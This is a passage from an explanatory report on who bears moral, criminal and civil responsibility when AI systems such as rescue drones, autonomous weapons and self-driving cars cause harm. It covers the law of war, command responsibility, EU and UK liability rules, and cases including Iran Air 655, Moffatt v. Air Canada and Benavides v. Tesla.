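Nyilasy and colleagues think participants should have split the responsibility evenly, because the story gave no reason to suspect either member of the team. That would be right for two human colleagues. But most philosophers in the dispute over responsibility gaps accept that a machine cannot deserve blame, and if they are right, it cannot deserve half. Participants might also reasonably assume that a bank employee can refuse to sign a loan and that the software cannot. Some of the shift towards the human may therefore be reasonable, but it looks unfair to blame the employee when nobody has shown that she did anything wrong.

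Other judgments of blame are harder to defend. Carro and Lagnado told some participants that the AI consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same innocent instruction. In the car studies, a machine that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 68 for blame and causation when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a human who had also failed, although the first machine had behaved the same way in both cases.

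Awad and colleagues worry that juries with this tendency would be too lenient with car makers and put too little pressure on them to improve their designs. The small difference in their national sample makes this less alarming, but an inquiry should still decide what each party did and could have done before considering who seems most to blame.

### What the expectation of blame may do to leaders

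The lending and car studies measured opinions and did not test how people behave when they expect blame. The behavior described next is therefore conjecture, though leaders have clear incentives to act this way.

A leader might refuse to delegate a decision to a machine, even when delegating would help, because she fears being blamed. Suppose that letting the drones land by themselves would save two more walkers in every 900 searches but injure one bystander. If the public would blame the coordinator for the injury but blame the weather for the two deaths, she protects herself by keeping the drones in the air.

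She might instead insist on approving every landing, so that nobody could accuse her of leaving the drones unsupervised. If she has no time to check the requests, her approval makes nobody safer, and it may not protect her from blame either. If a drone lands on somebody with her approval, she and the drone have both made a mistake, and readers of the car stories blamed the human more in that situation.

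The way people assign blame could also encourage leaders to give vague instructions. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, people blamed the user far less for setting an aim than for specifying the method. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the user who specified the method had asked for a crime. But a coordinator who sets a 30-metre limit gives critics a specific decision to call too short, which she could avoid by just telling the drones to find the walker. Even worse, Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers may learn not to correct a machine's mistakes so that the machine gets the blame.

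Fear of blame might also lead people to hide errors. If a drone comes down three metres from a hiker and nobody is hurt, the coordinator may be the only person who knows. Reporting it invites questions about her supervision, but if she keeps quiet, the drone's maker never learns that its detector missed someone. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend reporting channels that make it safe for employees to admit near misses, and clear records of what the AI recommended and who could override it. They have not tested either measure. A rescue service could test the first by promising not to discipline anyone for a near miss they report promptly, then comparing the number of reports with the number of close landings in the drones' logs.

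## What does the law of war require of a commander who uses autonomous systems?

The public may blame a commander as soon as a machine under his command kills the wrong people, but a criminal court can convict him only if prosecutors prove every element of a particular crime. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, does not apply to the coordinator's peacetime mountain search, so this section uses a military example. Suppose an army major leads four armed drones and a planning program. He orders them to destroy enemy supply trucks in a valley between 2 and 4 p.m. and lets the drones decide on each strike. One of them hits a minibus and kills six civilians. The log shows that the drone classified the minibus as a supply truck, but nobody can explain why.

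Investigators could accuse the major of ordering an unlawful attack, neglecting precautions, or failing to control subordinates who committed crimes, and they would need different evidence for each.

### Ordering an unlawful attack

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Anyone who orders such an attack is liable along with the people who carry it out. If the major had sent his drones to kill everyone in a village, he would be liable despite their autonomy, because they would be his weapons just as artillery would be.

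He did not want to hit a minibus, so the question is what he knew. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this awareness as requiring virtual certainty, so knowing about a risk is not enough. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a reckless commander's guilt may depend on which court tries him.

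Suppose the major had read a test report saying that 2 per cent of the drones' strikes hit civilian vehicles by mistake. Any single strike is unlikely to be a mistake, but if he authorises 200, he should expect about four mistakes, and the chance of none is below 2 per cent. He is then practically certain that his drones will kill civilians, though he does not know which strikes will do so. Even so, he is aiming at trucks, and the law of war tolerates some expected civilian harm in attacks on military targets. The report would be stronger evidence that he took too few precautions than that he was attacking civilians.

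Opaque autonomous weapons make it easier for a commander to deny knowing what they would strike. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that users of these weapons likely "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". Such a commander can truthfully say he did not know the drone would hit a minibus.

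But prosecutors have to prove what the major knew about the drone, not explain why it selected its target. They can use test reports, briefings, messages from his operators and the results of earlier strikes. A system's opacity therefore protects a commander most the first time it fails in a particular way. If this was the third minibus the drone had hit in a week and the major had read about the other two, he could hardly claim ignorance, even if the classifier was still opaque.

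### Precautions before and during the attack

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

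Most of these duties apply before launch, when the commander still has time to think. The major should have found out how the drones distinguish a truck from a minibus, whether anyone had tested them in similar terrain, and who uses the valley road in the afternoon.

Limits on time and area matter because the commander's information goes out of date and because mistaken strikes add up. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour use the road and the drones mistake 2 per cent of them for supply trucks. The commander should expect 0.4 mistaken strikes in a two-hour window, but nearly five if he leaves the drones on patrol for 24 hours. Adding a second valley with the same traffic would double either figure.

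The duty to cancel is harder to carry out. A convoy of refugees may turn onto the road when nobody is watching the valley. Either the drones must detect such a change and hold their fire, or a person must be watching with enough time to intervene. One person can watch only a few drones properly.

Neglecting precautions is a breach of the law of war, but the Rome Statute does not make it a crime in itself. National military law can punish some of these failures. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty even when it is only negligent. A court could also treat a commander's failure to ask obvious questions as evidence of recklessness, where recklessness is enough to convict.

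### Article 28, element by element

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out what prosecutors must prove against a military commander.

| Element | With a platoon of soldiers | With four drones |
|---|---|---|
| The accused is a military commander, or effectively acts as one | The major qualifies | The major qualifies |
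| He has effective command and control over the forces | He gives orders and can enforce them | He can recall the drones, though perhaps not in time to stop a strike |
| The forces commit a crime within the Court's jurisdiction | A soldier deliberately shoots civilians | A drone misclassifies a minibus, which is not a crime |
| The crime results from his failure to control them properly | He ignored signs of indiscipline | He may have set careless limits, but no crime resulted |
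| He knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit such crimes | Earlier reports described shootings | Earlier reports described misclassifications |
| He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution | He did not arrest or report the soldier | He can ground a drone, but nobody can prosecute it |

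The case against the major fails at the third element. The Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and war crimes require a mental state that a drone does not have. Prosecutors cannot easily apply the article to machines, because the Statute requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

Article 28 still applies to the people who work with the machine. Suppose a sergeant loads a target profile that covers every vehicle in the valley, knowing that families are fleeing along the road. The sergeant may have committed a war crime, and the major is liable if he should have known about it and did nothing. A civilian superior, such as a manager whose company flies drones under contract, is harder to convict. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

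The duty to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates also has limits. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of failing to prevent or punish crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, by three votes to two. The majority thought that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding remotely. A commander of drones hundreds of miles away could make a similar argument.

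A commander can be convicted under the "should have known" standard, which is much lower than virtual certainty, only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Because a drone cannot commit a crime, a major who should have known that his drones would shoot civilians may have committed no international crime, even though he could be a war criminal if his soldiers had done the shooting. States could remove this difference by creating an offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon.

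### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' conduct on duty counts as the state's conduct even if they exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I also makes a state at war responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

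The major and the officers who accepted the drone into service are members of the armed forces, so their decisions make the strike attributable to the state, even though the drone itself is not a member. The victims' government therefore does not have to identify the person whose mistake caused the deaths, or prove that anyone meant to kill civilians.

A claim against a state must show that the state broke the law. If everyone involved took all feasible precautions and the drone failed in a way nobody could have expected, the strike may have been lawful, as it may be when a careful human pilot makes an honest mistake. Enforcement is also weak. Victims' families often cannot sue a foreign state themselves, and a state that pays them may do so without admitting that it broke the law.

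### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft automatically and can guide missiles to them. The ship's captain, William Rogers, authorised the launch while his crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis did not choose the target.

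Rogers relied on his crew, who reported that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, gaining speed and ignoring repeated radio warnings. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. But the data recorded by Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing and broadcasting a civilian identification code. The captain of a nearby frigate had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

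The Navy's investigation blamed the crew's stress and mistaken expectations, and found that Aegis had worked as designed. But the design made some of the crew's mistakes more likely. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. One operator probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner took off. The ship's computers had also given the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to another aircraft. Later analysts suggested that someone may have looked up the old number and read out the other aircraft's descent instead.

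Rogers would be hard to convict by any of the three routes. He believed he was firing at a fighter, so he did not intend to attack civilians. His crew made honest mistakes in their reports, so no subordinate had committed a crime he could be held responsible for. The best argument against him is that he did not take adequate precautions, because the correct altitude was available on the ship and another captain had interpreted the contact correctly. The Navy did not discipline him, and the Secretary of Defense rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated air defence. Rogers later received a medal for his service commanding the ship.

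Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims. It expressed deep regret but did not accept legal responsibility.

In this case people misread correct data from the machine. In March 2003, near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery itself made the error, classifying a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot the jet down, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad for the threats in Iraq. It also criticised the crew's training, and found that the battery lacked its full communications equipment and that the jet's identification system had probably failed. Killing allies by mistake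 is not normally a war crime, but the classification error could just as well have involved a civilian aircraft.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI models to identify likely targets, but that does not show that a model chose the school. Under the rules on precautions, investigators would need to find out when anyone last checked the label, and whether the officer who approved the strike had a feasible way to check it again.

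### Is there an accountability gap?

Lawyers who believe in an accountability gap are concerned with criminal convictions, so their claim is narrower than that of philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes the gap as the difficulty of attributing war crimes to people who have little or no control over a weapon's targeting. If none of them had the required intent or knowledge, the deaths do not meet the definition of a war crime.

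Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, points out that the same is true when a human soldier kills civilians by mistake. He thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing one. That depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose human crews wrongly hit civilians in four attacks out of 100, and one of the four is a crime. Drones making the same 100 attacks wrongly hit civilians in two, and neither is a crime. The number of wrongful strikes for which nobody can be convicted falls from three to two, but their share of all wrongful strikes rises from 75% to 100%. People who care most about saving civilians will prefer the drones, though anyone more concerned with punishing crimes may see a loss.

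Bo does not accept that either gap is inevitable, and she rejects the human-versus-machine framing behind Heller's comparison. Armed forces mostly use AI together with people. Programmers set parameters, other workers label the training data, and software such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender helps produce targets for people to consider. Control is spread across these stages, and a wrongful strike is likely to result from several linked errors. She therefore wants accountability to cover errors across the whole targeting system, and argues that the main pillars of war crimes law need rethinking.

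The airliner and Tornado cases both fit her description of linked errors. Blaming only the machine or only the crew would not have given investigators enough information to prevent another accident. But spreading the error over a system creates a problem for prosecutors, because a court has to convict individuals. If a programmer knew about the false alarms, an intelligence officer knew about the refugees and the major knew the timing of the strike, perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty. Bo's approach seems most useful for establishing state responsibility and for deciding whom an inquiry should question.

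In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that any responsibility gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from AI itself. Commanders who set the types of target and other limits remain responsible for what their weapons do within those limits, even though they have delegated the execution. He worries that leaders will use confidence scores and approval procedures as a "moral car wash", so that a killing feels technically authorised and nobody feels responsible for it. Detailed logs do not prevent this, because they can record what happened without making anyone answer for it.

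Filler also argues that commanders may not use an opaque weapon in a setting where they cannot reliably understand it, because the law of war requires them to reasonably foresee their weapons' effects. A simpler weapon may then be the better choice. But he thinks commanders can also be at fault for refusing AI, since rejecting a well-constrained system that would have spared civilians means accepting avoidable deaths.

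Filler illustrates how far command responsibility goes with the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The Navy relieves her of command because she is responsible for the ship whether or not she is on the bridge. This professional sanction needs much less proof than a criminal conviction, so institutions can hold commanders to account without closing the gap in criminal law. In the case of the *Vincennes*, the Navy could have disciplined Rogers without showing that he had committed a war crime. It decided not to, which supports Filler's point about institutional choice.

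Some governments and military lawyers think existing law is enough if commanders learn a system's limits and restrict where and for how long it operates. This view is persuasive for state responsibility and military discipline, because the rules on precautions already apply to the decisions a commander makes before launch. It is less persuasive for international criminal law, because a careless commander can break those rules without committing an international crime.

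### What American and British policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' hardware and software must undergo rigorous testing. The weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or seek the operator's input. According to an official summary by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care. Some kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

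The directive does not require a human to approve each strike. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. He was in charge of the Pentagon's update of the policy in 2022. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command. On Horowitz's reading, the major could leave individual strikes to his drones if the weapon had passed its reviews and the limits he set for them reflected enough human judgement, but the directive does not specify how much is enough.

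The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets may therefore fall outside it, even if an officer with little time accepts almost everything the software suggests.

The policy may already have changed. In June 2026, President Trump signed *national security presidential memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version dated 25 January 2023 as current.

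Congress has also been considering limits. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, again without saying what that involves. It would also require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a separate dispute over who may set limits. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

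Britain uses a different phrase, "appropriate human oversight", in a November 2024 defence publication that sets this as a requirement and is quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Related British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through human involvement that suits the context. "Oversight" may suggest a person watching the weapon, but such involvement could also mean setting the weapon's limits beforehand. Under either country's policy, the major would need to show why his degree of involvement was appropriate for that valley on that afternoon.

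### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the treaty's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed to define an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human user. This definition would cover the major's drones but not software that only proposes targets.

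The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements for a future agreement and leaves open whether that agreement should be binding. The ICRC (2026) had welcomed the draft elements in August, but said a binding treaty would need several more.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block a mandate, even though the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks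 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the outcome "watered-down".

The experts instead have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. A voluntary framework could give commanders clearer guidance on testing, time limits and supervision, but even a binding protocol would not by itself amend Article 28.

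## What does civil law require of the person in charge?

Prosecutors cannot convict a commander of a war crime without proving what he intended or knew. The bystander on the mountain has less to prove, because a civil court can order compensation even if everyone involved meant well. But he still has to identify the right defendant. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that liability in a human-machine team will depend on how the humans and machines interact. They are writing about military teams, but a court would face the same difficulty with the search team. Whether the coordinator was careless depends partly on what the drone's camera showed her, which depended partly on where she had sent the drone.

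Lawmakers disagree about who should be mainly liable. Some rules place liability on the person in charge, others protect that person while the machine is operating, and others divide liability among the organisations that make and use the machine. All of these rules supplement older grounds for compensation.

### Negligence, employers and products

To win a negligence claim, the bystander would have to show that the coordinator had a duty to take care around people near the search, that she took less care than a reasonable coordinator would have, and that this caused his injury. His claim is good if she never asked how her drones choose a landing spot, but poor if she asked, checked the test results and set a sensible distance from people.

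The bystander would rarely collect compensation from the coordinator personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a rescuer on foot carelessly ran into the bystander, the rescue service would owe him compensation. But a drone is not an employee and cannot be careless, so if a drone caused the same injury and the coordinator took proper care, the service may owe nothing. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that organisations be liable for machines that do the work of human helpers as they would be for the helpers. The EU has not adopted this as a general rule.

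The service itself can also be negligent, for instance by giving the coordinator four drones when its own exercises showed that she could watch only two.

Under product liability, a maker pays for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful the maker was. The court examines how safe the product was. A drone that lands on people in plain view is probably defective, but one that fails to detect a man under a tree once in a million landings may not be, because the law does not require products to be perfectly safe.

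### The pilot and the ship's master

Under the US federal aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. The rule makes no exception for when an autopilot is flying. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain this in writing if the regulator asks.

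This rule would probably not cover the search drones, because an earlier provision in eCFR excludes most aircraft that come under Part 107, the American rules for small drones. But Part 107 similarly makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the drone, and requires her to make sure that it will not put other people in undue danger if she loses control of it for any reason. It also forbids one person to act as remote pilot of several drones at once, unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Before an American coordinator could take charge of four drones, her service would therefore need a waiver, more pilots or a separate authorisation for public agencies. To apply for a waiver, someone would at least have to explain how she could supervise them all.

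The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has kept the traditional role of the master for ships that may have nobody on board. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. The code makes a human master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whatever the ship is doing by itself. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns on one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

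The Code also sets out what a master needs to carry this responsibility. The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and work independently of the system. If a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review whether their original assumptions still hold. A rescue service could review its own assumptions in the same way whenever it buys another drone.

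Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. His example is a master on land, who cannot fulfil the duty to help people in distress at sea unless the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew. The coordinator had such a gap, since she could recall any drone but had only seconds to do so.

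The MASS Code is voluntary for now. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

Leite Neves da Luz stresses that the Code does not settle who is liable in civil or criminal law. The American pilot rules do not order compensation either, although a court may treat a breach as evidence of negligence. These rules make it clear whom to question and give someone the authority to refuse an unsafe operation. If that person lacks real control, the rules can create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

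### The user of a self-driving car

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves the person in the driving seat of responsibility while the car drives itself. It follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* explains that the Commissions considered the usual levels of automation legally meaningless. In their view, a vehicle either drives itself or does not, and the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system should be responsible when it does. Otherwise, the driver is responsible.

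The Commissions thought it unfair to prosecute someone for a mistake the system made while she was entitled to leave the driving to it, partly because people who only watch a machine find it hard to stay alert. They also concluded that a car is not self-driving if somebody has to watch the road and step in without being asked. Under this definition, a company cannot sell a car as self-driving while relying on the customer to catch the car's mistakes.

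The Act calls the protected person the user-in-charge. She sits where she could take control, but she commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. If the car jumps a red light, a regulator can raise it with the company responsible for the system. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy. She must also stay fit to drive and able to notice a request to take over, so she may look away from the road but should not go to sleep.

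The car may issue a transition demand, which is a request for the user to take control within a set period. The demand has to be clear enough for her to notice and early enough for her to work out what is happening on the road. Once the period ends, she is legally responsible as a driver again, whether or not she has taken the wheel. The car must still be able to handle the situation safely if she doesn't respond.

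Each authorised car has a company that must keep it driving safely and legally. The regulator can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, so victims don't have to sue a software company or wait for experts to resolve disputes about its code. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

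The government has said it aims to put the full 2024 scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well transition demands will work on ordinary roads. They would need changes to work for a search team, because a period long enough for one user of one car may be too short for a coordinator who receives requests from three drones at once. The Act's separate arrangement for vehicles with no user-in-charge is a better model for her, because it requires a licensed operator, normally an organisation, to oversee the journey.

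### European duties on makers and users

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

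Article 26 covers organisations that use such systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it has become dangerous. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. The rescue service would owe these duties, not the coordinator. If the service put an untrained volunteer in charge, it could face a fine, but the volunteer would not have breached Article 26.

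These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The listed uses include dispatching emergency services and prioritising calls, so they might cover the planning program. Drones come under EU aviation law, and the AI Act mostly leaves similar requirements for them to future aviation rules.

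The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation, so the bystander would turn to national negligence law or to the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A maker also remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

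The installer may be liable too. The directive treats a firm as a manufacturer if it substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control. Shortening the distance the drones keep from people might count as a substantial change, although a court would ask whether the maker had designed that setting for customers to adjust. If several companies are liable, the bystander can claim the whole amount from any of them, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

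Under the directive, a maker can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence matters for learning machines, but it does not apply merely because the maker's own engineers failed to find the defect. It would probably fail for the search drone, because a test with a dummy on the ground would have shown that the drone ignored bystanders.

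### Blaming the machine in court

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law still lets defendants argue that their conduct did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault. The claimant still has to prove negligence or a product defect. A careful coordinator in California could therefore explain what she had checked and why the risk seemed small, but she could not end the case by saying that the drone had picked the spot by itself. This is close to Himmelreich's position on moral responsibility, since the coordinator has to justify the risk but need not be at fault.

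A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). While arranging travel after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Air Canada did not give such refunds after travel, as another page of its website stated, and it refused to pay.

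The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

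In effect, the airline had to honour a discount that no employee had approved. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but a business that uses software agents to answer customers would be unwise to expect a different outcome. The decision helps the bystander less, because Air Canada could have prevented the mistake by checking its chatbot's answers about a published policy, whereas the rescue service may have had no way to inspect the drone's landing software.

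### Proving a claim against an opaque machine

Opacity is usually a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim than to a product claim. To show that the maker's engineers were negligent, the bystander has to point to something they should have done differently, which is hard if nobody can say why the drone chose its spot. For a product claim, he can concentrate on what the drone did. Film of it descending onto a man in an orange jacket in good light is strong evidence of a defect, even if nobody can explain the software. In many American states, however, someone who claims that a design is defective must show that a safer one was feasible, which usually requires experts and the company's internal records.

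The new European directive tackles this problem in two ways. If the bystander presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or
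- the injury came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

A further presumption is meant for technically complex cases. Suppose the maker hands over everything it has, but the bystander's experts still cannot explain the landing. If proof remains excessively difficult and the bystander shows that a defect probably existed, the court must presume the defect. It can likewise presume that the defect caused the injury. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a gust of wind threw the drone off course. But if nobody can explain what happened and the evidence points to a defect, the company that built the opaque system, and knows most about it, loses.

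Drones put on the market before the directive's start date remain under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, which contain no such presumptions. For years, people injured by two rescue services flying the same model could therefore have different chances of proving a claim, depending on when each drone went on the market.

Disclosure helps only if the evidence still exists. The MASS Code recommends keeping data for at least 30 days. A bystander who spends two months in hospital before he consults a lawyer could miss that period, and might miss the AI Act's six months as well. The directive gives him three years to sue from when he knows about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A rescue service should therefore copy and preserve all its logs, including any that may count against it, as soon as anyone is hurt.

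### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on a person and a machine sharing control concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

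Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout, and Tesla blamed him. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* reports that this defence had succeeded in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking. The Florida case was the first in which the victim was neither driving nor riding in the Tesla. The judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective, and let the case go to trial.

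In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. These percentages reflect the jury's judgment of fault and do not measure causal responsibility. Total compensation was about $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its own third. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks that share down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

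The trial also showed how much can depend on access to data. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. In October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Most injured bystanders could not count on finding such a researcher.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber and Florida's attorney general have both asked the court to overturn the verdict. The attorney general argues that the court should at least reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million.

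Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla, focuses on the punitive damages. The claimants tried the case only on strict liability, which does not require proof that Tesla was careless, while Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct about as bad as criminal manslaughter. The group argues that a car maker should not have to pay them if it followed industry standards, if it worked to reduce the risk, or if a third party was mainly at fault. The contrast between the two legal standards is a serious point. But a rule that spares the maker whenever the user is mainly at fault would be dangerous for machines that encourage people to stop paying attention, because worse behavior by users would give the maker more protection from punishment.

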